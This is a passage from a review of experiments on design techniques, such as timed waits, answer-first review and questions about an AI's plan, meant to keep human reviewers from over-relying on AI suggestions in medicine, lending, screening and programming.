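The researchers also interviewed the in-person participants. Many said they had used the wait to think about how they and the algorithm each arrived at an estimate, and to compare the two. This supports the assumption behind the design, although people don't always report their thinking accurately, and an interviewer's questions can encourage them to describe more reflection than there was.

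A wait can also change behaviour without prompting any reflection, because people judge an answer by how long it took. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people considered slow predictions from an algorithm less accurate than fast ones. People think prediction is easy for a computer, so they take slowness as a sign of difficulty. The evidence is fairly broad, as Maastricht University's *A system's response time and its psychological consequences* counts nine studies with 1,928 participants, on topics from sports results to employee absence. A delay might therefore reduce agreement with wrong suggestions just by lowering trust in the AI, but then it should also reduce agreement with correct ones. Park and colleagues found the reverse for good algorithms, so distrust can't fully explain their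 result, but it could have contributed to the result of the meal experiment.

A delay can instead make people think more highly of a chatbot's replies. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The first word of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The wait did not significantly affect how many prompts people wrote or how often they copied the output. But people who waited 2 seconds rated the replies less thoughtful (5.76 on a seven-point scale) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11).

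Tan and colleagues asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected them. Sixty-three said it had little or no effect, and 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only five mentioned using the time, for example to reread the instructions or plan their next question. All five had waited 9 seconds, which was not the longest delay tested.

These responses are hard to reconcile with Park's interviews. The difference may come from the task, since Park's participants had a picture to judge while they waited, whereas Tan's were waiting for text that did not exist yet. If so, a timed wait suits the review of scans and applications better than the review of generated text. Tan and colleagues did not measure whether people caught errors, so the study shows how people use and interpret a delay but not whether it makes them better reviewers.

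The message shown during the delay probably matters too. People who read "AI is processing the image" may credit the AI with effort, and the message is untrue if the answer is ready. Tan made a related point to Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, saying that a designer who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it is "could just make it slow". Asking reviewers to decide what they expect to see would be more honest and would use the delay as intended, though they could still ignore the message.

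Outside the laboratory, waiting seems to have little effect on how people judge an answer, but it makes them less likely to continue the conversation. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Congestion at the companies supplying the models delayed some answers, independently of their content. Across 324,029 conversations, slower answers were not detectably more or less likely to win votes, but each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points. Follow-up questions are one way to probe an answer, so a delay meant to encourage checking could discourage some of it. However, these delays were accidental, and they affected casual users who were free to leave, unlike an employee who has to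 finish a review.

The same website sometimes displayed a stored answer all at once instead of word by word. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared word by word and 29% when it appeared all at once, and voters more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect. The way a suggestion appears can evidently change people's opinion of its content, so an experiment on delays needs to keep the display style the same.

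The length of the wait has to fit the task. Participants in the meal experiment took about 15 minutes for 26 meals, or 35 seconds each, so a 30-second wait was long enough to work out a full answer. The same wait would cover only a tenth of a five-minute check. Waiting 30 seconds on each of 100 items also adds up to 50 minutes. If the AI is wrong on two of those items, and the wait alone produces the whole 19-point gain from the meal experiment, the reviewer gets 0.4 more of the faulty items right on average. That is about two hours of waiting per extra error corrected.

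### When the suggestion is one click away

An on-request design depends on people waiting before they press the button for the AI's suggestion. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides evidence on how readily people press it. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong almost every time.

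In one of the five experiments, participants who could ask for advice did so on an average of 5.27 of the six questions. They got 11% of the answers right and declined to answer 2% of the questions, while people without AI got 28% right and declined 32%. In another experiment with the same set-up, except that the advice appeared automatically, people with AI got 7% right and declined 1%. Hiding the advice behind a button therefore seems to have helped very little, although this compares two separate experiments.

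Paying participants for accuracy made about as much difference as the button. When they gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, they asked for advice on 4.53 questions on average and got 16% right. This effect fits the cost-benefit account of overreliance, but even these participants asked for advice on about three-quarters of the questions and did worse than people without AI.

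The experiments are a hard test of showing the AI's suggestion only on request, because participants had to answer from memory, had nothing on the screen to check the advice against, and could reasonably expect an AI to know about films. A reviewer looking at a scan or a contract can check the suggestion against it. Still, people who are unsure usually ask for the suggestion, and they are the most likely to accept a wrong one.

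### Seeing the suggestion after answering

Like the 2021 experiment, *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested cognitive forcing functions on decisions about food, but it did not use a timed wait or a button. It asked 108 people to make 20 meal-planning decisions for managing diabetes. Everyone answered each question alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, and then saw it again with one of six kinds of support, such as a written explanation, the AI's confidence level or a set of questions. The first two steps resemble the "update" design.

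The results show how well an answer survives the AI's disagreement.

| | Decisions | Right before seeing the suggestion | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 486 | 203 (42%) | 128 (26%) |
| AI right | 1,674 | 1,193 (71%) | 1,331 (80%) |

When the AI was wrong, participants abandoned 94 (46%) of the 203 right answers they had reached before seeing its suggestion. When the AI was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 mistakes but changed 62 right answers to wrong ones. Total accuracy rose from 65% to 68% because the AI was right on more than three-quarters of the questions.

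The comparison between the six kinds of support is less informative. Only 18 people used each one, and the paper's text and tables attribute some of the same results to different designs. For example, the text reports a significant fall in trust among people who got questions from the AI, while the table lists the same figures under a chart of past performance. The evidence is clearest for confidence levels, which came with a significant gain in accuracy. Because every participant answered before seeing the AI's suggestions, the experiment can't show how many more wrong suggestions they would have accepted if they had seen them first.

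## Requiring the reviewer's own answer or plan first

Answer-first review makes the reviewer commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's output. Researchers use the same arrangement, which they call a judge-advisor system, to study how people take advice. In a typical trial, described in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the participant reads a profile of a person, makes a yes-or-no prediction about that person, and rates their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 7. The participant then sees the AI's prediction with an explanation. To show that they have read the explanation, they must pick out the features it highlights. They then predict again and rate their confidence again.

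A loan officer might open an application, record "refuse, fairly sure", and only then see that the AI system recommends approval. The officer goes back to the application to find out what one of them missed, then keeps the decision, changes it, or asks a colleague to decide.

The design is meant to avoid anchoring, since officers can't be pulled towards an answer they haven't seen. *First Impressions* (2026) found such a pull with AI-written summaries of customer reviews, which swayed people most when they came first. When people had already read the reviews, the summary often did not change their opinion at all. The design is also meant to make officers notice disagreement. Someone who has written "refuse" has a specific reason to look again when the screen shows "approve".

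Answering first is meant to keep reviewers from anchoring on the AI's answer and to alert them to a possible error when the two answers differ. These purposes can conflict, because reviewers who have committed to an answer may avoid anchoring but defend their own answer and ignore the disagreement.

A recorded first answer also makes reliance easier to measure. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes for cases where either the reviewer's first answer or the AI's is right, but not both. If the reviewer was right, they can keep their answer (correct self-reliance) or switch to the AI's (over-reliance, in the narrower sense some researchers use). If the reviewer was wrong, they can switch to the AI's answer (correct AI reliance) or keep their own (incorrect self-reliance). When the two first answers agree, nobody can tell whether the reviewer relied on the AI, because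 they would have given that answer anyway.

### What a disagreement is worth

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, the AI is right on 90 and the reviewer, working alone, is right on 80. Their errors are independent, so a case the AI gets wrong is no harder than usual for the reviewer.

| | AI right (90) | AI wrong (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's first answer right (80) | 72 (agree) | 8 (disagree) |
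| Reviewer's first answer wrong (20) | 18 (disagree) | 2 (agree) |

The reviewer and the AI disagree in 26 cases, of which 8 are AI errors and 18 are the reviewer's. In two other cases both are wrong, and because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, they agree and the error goes unnoticed. Disagreement therefore flags 8 of the AI's 10 errors, but the final result depends on how the reviewer resolves the disagreements.

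| After a disagreement, the reviewer | Right answers out of 100 | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 80 | 80% | 20% |
| Tosses a coin | 85 | 40% | 10% |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 90 | 0% | 0% |
| Lets a colleague decide, who is also right 80% of the time and errs independently | 93 | 64% | 4% |
| Always works out which answer is right | 98 | 80% | 0% |

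A reviewer who always keeps their own answer does no better than someone without AI, and one who always accepts the AI's answer does no better than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the reviewer must settle more than 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly, or about 70%. The colleague does this, but it requires 26 extra examinations.

When the reviewer's answer differs from the AI's, the reviewer is usually wrong, and this becomes more likely as the AI improves. With an AI that is right 96% of the time, the reviewer is at fault in 19 of about 22 disagreements (86%). A reviewer who learns this from experience has good reason to defer to the AI, but the habit becomes dangerous if the AI starts to fail.

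The reviewer's and the AI's errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because some cases, such as blurred scans, are hard for both. If the reviewer is also wrong on 6 of the 10 cases the AI gets wrong, disagreements fall to 18 and unseen errors rise from 2 to 6. Shared errors are easier to catch in tasks with many possible answers, because the reviewer and the AI may give different wrong diagnoses and so still disagree.

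British breast screening uses this method with pairs of people. Two readers examine each mammogram, and others arbitrate when they disagree (at some centres, whenever either reader wants to recall the woman for more tests). Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with a Google AI system, using past records of 45,602 women. Twenty-two readers then worked in pairs to arbitrate. Because the records covered more than three years of follow-up, the researchers could also count cancers found only later.

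| | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Cancers found between screenings:* recalled by either reader | 15% | 32% |
| *Cancers found between screenings:* recalled after arbitration | 6% | 9% |
| *Cancers found at the next screening:* recalled by either reader | 13% | 34% |
| *Cancers found at the next screening:* recalled after arbitration | 6% | 8% |
| *No cancer:* correctly not recalled, before arbitration | 91% | 88% |
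| *No cancer:* correctly not recalled, after arbitration | 97% | 97% |

The arbitrators removed most of the false alarms, but they also rejected most of the cancers the AI had caught early. They overruled 93 of the AI's recalls of women who did have cancer. In 36 of the 84 cases where experts had marked the cancer's position, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had little reason to believe it. Reviewers should be more likely to accept an AI's correct answer if it also shows them where to look.

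Settling disagreements also takes time. Arbitrations rose by 53%, although Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40% because the AI did half of the first examinations. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, puts the rise in arbitrations at 60% and the time saved at 32%.

People may also settle a disagreement differently when they know that the other opinion comes from a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked first readings by an AI system or another radiologist, and half the time they knew which it was. They corrected 19% of first readings when they knew and 14% when they did not. They were also better at correcting the AI's errors than a colleague's, mainly by removing its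 false alarms, but they dismissed 13 marks where the AI had found a real cancer. These radiologists saw the first reading before forming their own view, so the experiment shows how people judge a second opinion but doesn't measure the effect of answering first.

### When the AI gets steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether answering first helps people notice that an AI system has broken down. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 (37.5%) were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 experienced doctors.

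Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers told them that it had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited the recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as a further clue that something was wrong.

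Half the participants saw the recommendation before hearing the sound. The others listened first, classified the sound and rated their confidence. They then saw the recommendation, could replay the sound, and classified it again.

Across both groups, final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and answering first gave no overall gain. In the last block, the answer-first group got 52% right, against 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first, a difference of little more than one sound per person. The effect of answering first changed significantly from block to block, but a rough calculation suggests that, with 24 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap as large as the one in the last block. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that answering first does harm, but better evidence that it did not help in the block with the most errors to catch.

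The answer-first group's accuracy before seeing the recommendations stayed stable across the blocks, so the group had not become worse at the task. In the last three blocks, that accuracy was higher than the accuracy people reached with the AI's help. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so every right first answer led to a disagreement, and anyone who then gave way replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The alarm went off on more than half of the sounds, and participants often took it to mean they were wrong.

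Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants (three in each group) mentioned the system's decline in reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed it becoming less reliable. Participants in the answer-first group were no more likely to say this (33%) than those in the other group (42%).

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. In the answer-first group, confidence in the first answer had dropped by the third block, although accuracy had not. Trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth block. The AI's advertised accuracy of 96% may have led people to question their own judgement first.

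That reaction is reasonable on a single case. As the example above shows, someone who is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time should expect to be the one who is wrong in 86% of disagreements. But they should also expect to disagree with the AI on only about 22 cases in 100. Disagreement on more than half of the cases is a sign that the advertised figure no longer holds. Participants would have had to count their disagreements to notice this, and they were not asked to.

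The evidence for this explanation is thin, and Schlicker and colleagues call it tentative. Participants rated their trust only once every five sounds, which makes a gradual fall harder to detect. Over the whole experiment, average confidence in the final answer and average trust fell by almost the same amount (0.35 and 0.37 points on five-point scales). The design also can't separate the effects of the wrong recommendations and the mismatched pictures. Few real systems would go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases.

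Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers share the job of detecting malfunctions, because they can follow trends across many patients. Answer-first review would help them, because software that records every first answer can report a jump in disagreements with the AI even when no individual doctor notices one.

### Trials with a more reliable AI

Results look better when the AI is mostly right. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know how each answer was produced scored it on a 19-point scale.

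The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4, instructed to work as a collaborator. Twenty-seven doctors could use it from the start. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google or medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into GPT-4. It gave its own analysis, followed by a table showing where it and the doctor agreed or differed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The doctors could question it further before keeping or revising their answers.

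Doctors who first answered without AI averaged 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Doctors who used the AI from the start averaged 85%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The three-point gap between the two groups' final scores was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored about nine points higher, and this difference was significant.

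On the parts where the answer-first doctors and the AI disagreed, the doctors' score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis. However, the trial doesn't report separately how they did when the AI was wrong, so it can't show whether answering first helped them catch more of its errors.

The design had a flaw, because the AI was itself anchored by the doctors' answers. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's first diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of the answer-first cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, quotes an instruction telling the system to analyse the case before considering the doctor's input. This should have prevented the anchoring, but the doctor's answers were already in the text the system was working from.

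An AI that repeats the reviewer's opinion is worse than one that makes its own mistakes, because its errors are not independent of the reviewer's. When the reviewer's diagnosis is wrong, the AI appears to confirm it, and nothing alerts the reviewer to the error. Telling the model to ignore the reviewer's answer was not enough. It is safer for the software to generate and store the AI's answer before the model receives the reviewer's, and only then have the model compare the two.

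In an earlier experiment, specialist reviewers hardly responded to disagreements with the AI. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and say which of 33 findings, such as signs of disease, were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight had to record provisional answers before seeing it.

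Those eight made 10,560 provisional judgements and changed 70 of them after seeing the AI's assessment. They revised only about 5% of the judgements on which they and the AI disagreed. Answering first reduced anchoring. When the AI flagged a finding, 65% of the answer-first judgements agreed that it was present, compared with 71% in the other group. But the results for the findings with the most reliable correct answers show that answering first reduced agreement with good and bad advice alike.

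| Share of judgements that were right | AI shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

These differences are small and uncertain. Taken at face value, they would cancel out only if the AI were wrong on a third of findings, but it was wrong on 6%. Overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups (91% and 90%), and the AI alone was more accurate than both (94%).

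The answer-first group was also less likely to seek help when they disagreed with the AI. When these radiologists had reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they said they would ask a colleague in 6% of cases, compared with 11% in the other group. For findings that need urgent care, the figures were 9% and 22%. Disagreement should prompt reviewers to check further, but answering first seems to have made this less likely. Individuals varied a lot, so the result needs repeating. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis works like an interruption, and that people find it hard to reverse a decision they have made.

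Answering first did not measurably slow the radiologists down. They spent an average of 191 seconds on each image, compared with 189 in the other group, partly because they often looked only briefly at the AI's assessment. They still felt more slowed down by the AI than the other group did, and found it useful on 17% of images, compared with 36%. But in the diagnosis trial, doctors who followed the answer-first instructions took about a minute and a half longer per case, up from roughly ten and a half minutes.

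In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) found a small advantage for answering first. They recruited 1,156 online workers to estimate the risk that a defendant would miss trial or be arrested again, and 732 to estimate the risk that a borrower would default. Each person judged 40 profiles in one of six designs. Each estimate scored 1 minus the squared difference between it and the outcome, so an estimate of 30% for a borrower who repaid scored 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

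| Average score | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's estimate shown from the start | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first: before seeing the algorithm's | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Own estimate first: final | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People scored best in both tasks with the answer-first design, by tiny but statistically significant margins. Most of the gain over working without the algorithm was already present in their first estimates, made before they saw the algorithm's estimate for that case. Green and Chen conclude that seeing the algorithm's estimates trained people. Someone who estimates 60% and then sees 30% can apply that correction to the next case. This helps only if the algorithm is good, since people could learn a bad one's errors in the same way.

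The design also had the smallest racial disparity. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than people's own, it raised their estimates more for black defendants than for white ones. Answering first shrank this gap by about 80% compared with showing the algorithm's estimate from the start. But people who answered first gave the algorithm's estimates no more weight when they were accurate than when they were not.

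### Why the results differ

The quality of the AI explains much of the pattern in these results. In the diagnosis trial, the X-ray study and both of Green and Chen's tasks, the AI alone scored higher than people using it. Relying more on such an AI tends to raise people's scores, so a design that makes them more independent loses some of that gain. The heart-sound experiment is the only one in which the AI became useless, and so the only one in which resisting it would have helped throughout a block.

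The catch rate can also improve without a rise in average accuracy. Of these studies, only the X-ray study compares the two orders separately for right and wrong advice, and its catch rate improved slightly. The 2021 meal experiment also found less reliance on wrong suggestions, but that result combines its "update" design with two others.

The studies also differ in what reviewers could use to resolve a disagreement with the AI. The doctors in the diagnosis trial got arguments for and against each option and could ask questions, so they could check the AI's reasons against the case. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI answered only "normal" or "abnormal". Participants could replay the recording but had no reasons to check, so they had to weigh their own ear against a system with an advertised accuracy of 96%. These were separate experiments with different tasks, so the comparison suggests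 an explanation but doesn't prove it.

This explanation fits both failures, though they are opposites. The radiologists kept nearly all their answers, while the participants in the heart-sound experiment gave up too many of theirs. Answering first produced disagreements with the AI in both experiments, but neither design made people investigate them. A stronger version would add a step only when the two answers differ, such as naming the deciding evidence or passing the case to a colleague who has seen neither answer. In the opening example, this would add work on 26 of the 100 cases.

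### Plans for open-ended work

If reviewers wrote a whole report or program before reading the AI's version, there would be little point in using the AI. Their first answer therefore has to be something smaller that they can compare with the AI's output.

| AI-generated work | What the reviewer records first | What counts as a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A report or legal brief | An outline of the main points and the evidence each one needs | A point or piece of evidence is missing, or an unexpected one appears |
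| A new program | Test cases, each with an input and the correct result | The program gives a different result |
| A change to an existing program | A prediction of which files will change and what must stay the same | The change affects something else |

These disagreements are less clear-cut than "yes" against "no". A good report can depart harmlessly from the reviewer's outline and cause false alarms. A report that follows the outline can still contain invented facts. Test cases work best, because software can run them and show exactly where the program and the reviewer differ. A prediction about a change takes less effort, but the reviewer must know the existing program well.

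Another option is to split a question into sub-questions and have people answer some of them without seeing the AI's answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tried this on 122 questions the AI was unsure about. Showing people the AI's answers made them more accurate where the AI was right but did not meaningfully help where it was wrong. This difference did not appear when people answered sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers.

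The closest experiment on programming comes from education. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, tested seven ways to make students engage with a program that an AI had written. They recommend Lead-and-Reveal, which hides the code at first. Before showing each line, the system asks the student what the program should do next. When the student answers correctly, the line appears with an explanation.

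In the first study, 82 students practised with one of the designs or with ordinary AI-generated code, then wrote similar programs without help. The Lead-and-Reveal group averaged 58% and the ordinary group 32%, but with about ten students in each group the difference was not significant. In the second study, 42 students used three of the designs in turn. Lead-and-Reveal averaged 55% and ordinary code 58%. The difference was again not significant, but students took 82% longer with Lead-and-Reveal.

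The main benefit that Kazemitabaar and colleagues report is better self-assessment. Students' confidence matched their later performance somewhat more closely after Lead-and-Reveal (a correlation of 0.26) than after ordinary code (0.16). Both correlations are weak, and the paper does not show that the difference is significant. A reviewer with a better sense of what they understand might know when to ask for help, but the studies did not test this. The studies also used Lead-and-Reveal only on code that was assumed to be correct, so they can't show whether it helps people catch errors.

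They do show how a required answer can become a token one. The first version used multiple-choice questions and allowed several attempts, so students could get through by guessing. One student complained of "constantly guessing what the AI was doing". The second version asked for short written answers, which an AI model checked before giving hints. This made guessing harder, but it also tied the student's reasoning more closely to the AI's solution. Ten of the 42 students complained that the method was inflexible.

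A system that accepts only the steps in the AI's own program may be acceptable for learning from correct code. In review it would defeat the purpose, because it would lead the reviewer through a faulty program one step at a time and get their agreement to each step. The reviewer's plan has to come from the original request, and the software should not grade it against the AI's solution before the reviewer has finished.

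A plan is useful only if a bad output could contradict it. Suppose an AI writes a program to split restaurant bills, and the program divides £10 between three people by charging each £3.33, which loses a penny. A reviewer who had already written "£10 between three people must add up to exactly £10" would catch the error, but the plan "handles normal and unusual amounts" fits almost any program, including this one. Such a vague plan leaves the reviewer as open to anchoring as before, because they have not yet worked out what the right result would be.

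Software can discourage perfunctory plans by asking for specific items, such as three inputs with their expected results, and showing them next to the output so that the reviewer has to address each one. It can reject a test case that lacks an expected result, but it can't detect whether the reviewer thought of the test or copied it from another chatbot. Copying is especially harmful because two AI systems may overlook the same problem. A short plan with a few exact predictions gives the reviewer less reason to copy than a page of general intentions, and is easier to compare with the output.

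## Questions and partial answers that make the reviewer examine the AI's reasoning

Some forcing functions show the reviewer the AI's output but make them work through it before accepting it. They suit long documents better than answer-first review does, because the reviewer doesn't have to produce anything from scratch. However, seeing the AI's version first can anchor the reviewer's judgment.

Suppose an AI system has written a report recommending that a shop open on Sundays. The table shows what the manager reviewing the report would have to do under five such designs.

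| Design | What the manager must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions question | Name something the AI took for granted | "Sunday customers will be new ones, not Saturday customers who switch" |
| What-if question | Pick a key step and say what would follow if it failed | "If the sales forecast is too high, we lose money on wages" |
| Written reason | Say why the report is acceptable | "The wage figure matches last month's rota" |
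| Rival hypotheses | Weigh evidence for and against each option, with no recommendation | Nearby shops gained trade on Sundays, but a trial last year cut Saturday sales |
| Partial explanation | Complete reasoning that the AI left unfinished | The AI gives the extra sales and costs, and the manager works out the profit |

Such work helps reviewers find errors only if it directs their attention to the right place.

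### Two kinds of question about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now write a plan before they produce a document or program. A plan is shorter than the finished work, so a reviewer can catch a misunderstanding in it with less effort, but people can also approve it without reading it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about the plan help.

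The researchers paid 214 people in Britain and the United States to review AI-written work on five tasks: a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a summary of council minutes and a summary of a news article. Everyone saw the same plans and drafts, which GPT-4o had written beforehand. The researchers had the model put an error into three of the plans, and the errors carried over into the drafts. The product-review plan emphasised praise, although many users had complained. The council plan left out the follow-up actions the task had asked for, and the news plan included irrelevant steps.

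Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready both were for use. They then completed the step for their group, rated readiness again and wrote feedback on anything that needed fixing.

| Group | People | Step before the final rating |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Open at least one step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed, by choosing from a list or writing an answer |
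| What-if | 50 | Choose the most critical step and write what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions questions, then the what-if questions |

The assumptions group missed the fewest planted errors and the what-if group missed the most. The difference was statistically significant, and the reported effect size implies a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. But neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions, and answering both kinds did not help either. No groups differed significantly in their false objections to the two sound drafts. The experiment gives a reason to prefer assumptions questions to what-if questions, but it doesn't show that either is better than a "Proceed" button.

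The control group did more reviewing than many real reviewers do. Its members also had to rate each draft twice and write feedback, and they knew good feedback could earn a bonus. Questions might make more difference to someone who would otherwise approve the work without looking at it, but this experiment didn't test that.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that what-if questions did worse because it is harder to imagine consequences across a whole plan than to find an assumption in one step. In separate interviews with 12 people, one described the what-if questions as "more mental work than I expected". The ratings support this explanation only weakly, since the assumptions questions were rated significantly less demanding than the combination, but not significantly less demanding than the what-if questions alone.

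The wording of a question may matter more than the effort of answering it. A what-if question focuses the reviewer on the most important step, which may not be the faulty one. The reviewer also has to say only what would happen if that step failed, and can do this well by explaining why the step matters, without questioning whether it is right.

The questions did have one useful effect in the interviews. People who had skipped the plan and gone straight to the draft now had to read the plan, and they often went back to the source material as well. This changed what people looked at, but we don't know whether they found more errors.

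Participants rated the combination significantly more helpful than either kind of question alone, although it did not measurably reduce overreliance. (The paper's abstract says people found the what-if questions more helpful, but the ratings of the two single designs did not differ significantly.) An organisation that asked its staff to choose a design might therefore end up with the longest set of questions and gain nothing from the extra time.

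### Conflicting results from the same data

The comparisons above treat every response as independent, although each participant gave several. Someone who misses one error is probably more likely to miss another, so assuming independence makes the results look more certain than they are. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also fitted a mixed model, which allows for differences between people and between tasks, and its results contradict the simple comparison.

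| Group | Accuracy rank in the simple comparison | Probability of accurate feedback in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 (best) | 33% |
| Both | 2 | 42% |
| No questions | 3 | 52% |
| What-if | 4 (worst) | 58% |

According to the model, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75). Taken literally, this means the questions made accurate feedback less likely.

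The most likely explanation is that the model's outcome is coded backwards, with 1 standing for a wrong judgement, even though the paper's appendix defines 1 as a correct one. The model puts the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the simple comparison. It also shows people as more accurate on the faulty drafts, when the simple comparison found them less accurate. The appendix also describes the assumptions group's low figure as a sign of fewer mistakes.

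If the coding is reversed, the model's accuracy estimates become 67% for assumptions questions, 58% for both types, 48% for no questions and 42% for what-if questions. Assumptions questions might then have beaten no questions. But the appendix is inconsistent on this comparison too, giving a p-value of 0.002 in one place and 0.33 in another. The second figure includes a correction for multiple comparisons, but that should not make so much difference. Until the researchers clarify the coding, the experiment does not show whether assumptions questions are better or worse than no questions.

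### A plan with a missing step

The council task is a good example of how much depends on the exact question. The request was for a summary for the mayor covering key decisions, discussions and action items. In shortened form, the AI's plan was:

1. Summarise the key agenda items.
2. Explain the background and purpose.
3. Note the stakeholders and their contributions.
4. Summarise the councilmembers' points.
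5. Record the decision and the vote.
6. Mention how the meeting ended, with the note of thanks.

None of the six steps covers action items. A reviewer can easily miss this because the steps all look sensible and nothing on the screen shows that one is missing. The first three questions in the table below come from the experiment, and the fourth is an alternative that starts from the request.

| Question | A plausible answer | Does it expose the gap? |
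|---|---|---|
| What does step 5 assume? | The vote settles the matter | No |
| What does step 6 assume? | Action items are not a priority for the mayor (one of the listed options) | Yes, if the reviewer remembers the request |
| Which step is most critical, and what if it failed? | Step 5, because the mayor would not learn the outcome | No |
| Which step delivers each thing the request asks for? | Decisions: step 5. Discussions: steps 3 and 4. Action items: none | Yes |

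Only the options for step 6 mentioned action items. A participant who opened one step at random had a one-in-six chance of seeing that hint, and one who opened three had a one-in-two chance. On average, participants opened more than the one required step.

Checking the plan against the request catches omissions, but it would not have caught the error in the product-review plan, because that plan had a step for everything requested. The error was in what one of those steps did. Asking what the AI assumed when it decided to emphasise praise is more likely to expose that kind of error. If a reviewer can answer only two questions about a plan, one should probably compare the plan with the request and the other should ask about the AI's assumptions.

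The council draft also shows a weakness in the scoring. The draft says the motion passed unanimously, but the transcript records only that it carried. A participant who objected to this had found a real problem. However, Ghosh and colleagues scored feedback against the errors they had planted, so this participant would probably have got no credit without also noticing the missing action items.

### Writing a reason for accepting

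Software can also require a written reason before it lets the reviewer approve. A reviewer who can't think of a good reason may then look again. In an experiment by Tetlock and Kim, people who expected to justify their judgements did better, which gives this some support. But those people expected to answer to somebody, and reviewers won't expect that if nobody reads what they write.

There is little direct evidence that writing down reasons helps people review AI work. Every group in the experiment on plans wrote feedback, so that experiment can't show what writing adds. In *AI Help Me Think but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two AIs for investment decisions, one that makes recommendations and one that builds on the user's own reasons. The second is a related design, but it is closer to answer-first review because the person reasons before the AI does.

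A reason written after reading the AI's answer is easier to fake, even unintentionally, because the reviewer may already have decided and can copy arguments from the AI's text. A reason like "Clear and well supported" would fit almost any report. A more useful reason cites something that would have been different if the work were wrong, such as the wage figure in the shop example, which the manager has to look up. The form could ask "What did you compare this with, and what did you find?" instead of "Why are you approving this?"

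Requiring a reason only for rejections makes accepting the easier choice and may increase overreliance, while requiring one only for approvals may lead reviewers to reject sound work to avoid writing. In the experiment on plans, participants who had no criticism could write "No feedback", so accepting a draft took two words and objecting to it took an explanation. Requiring a short reason for both decisions removes this imbalance but takes time on every item.

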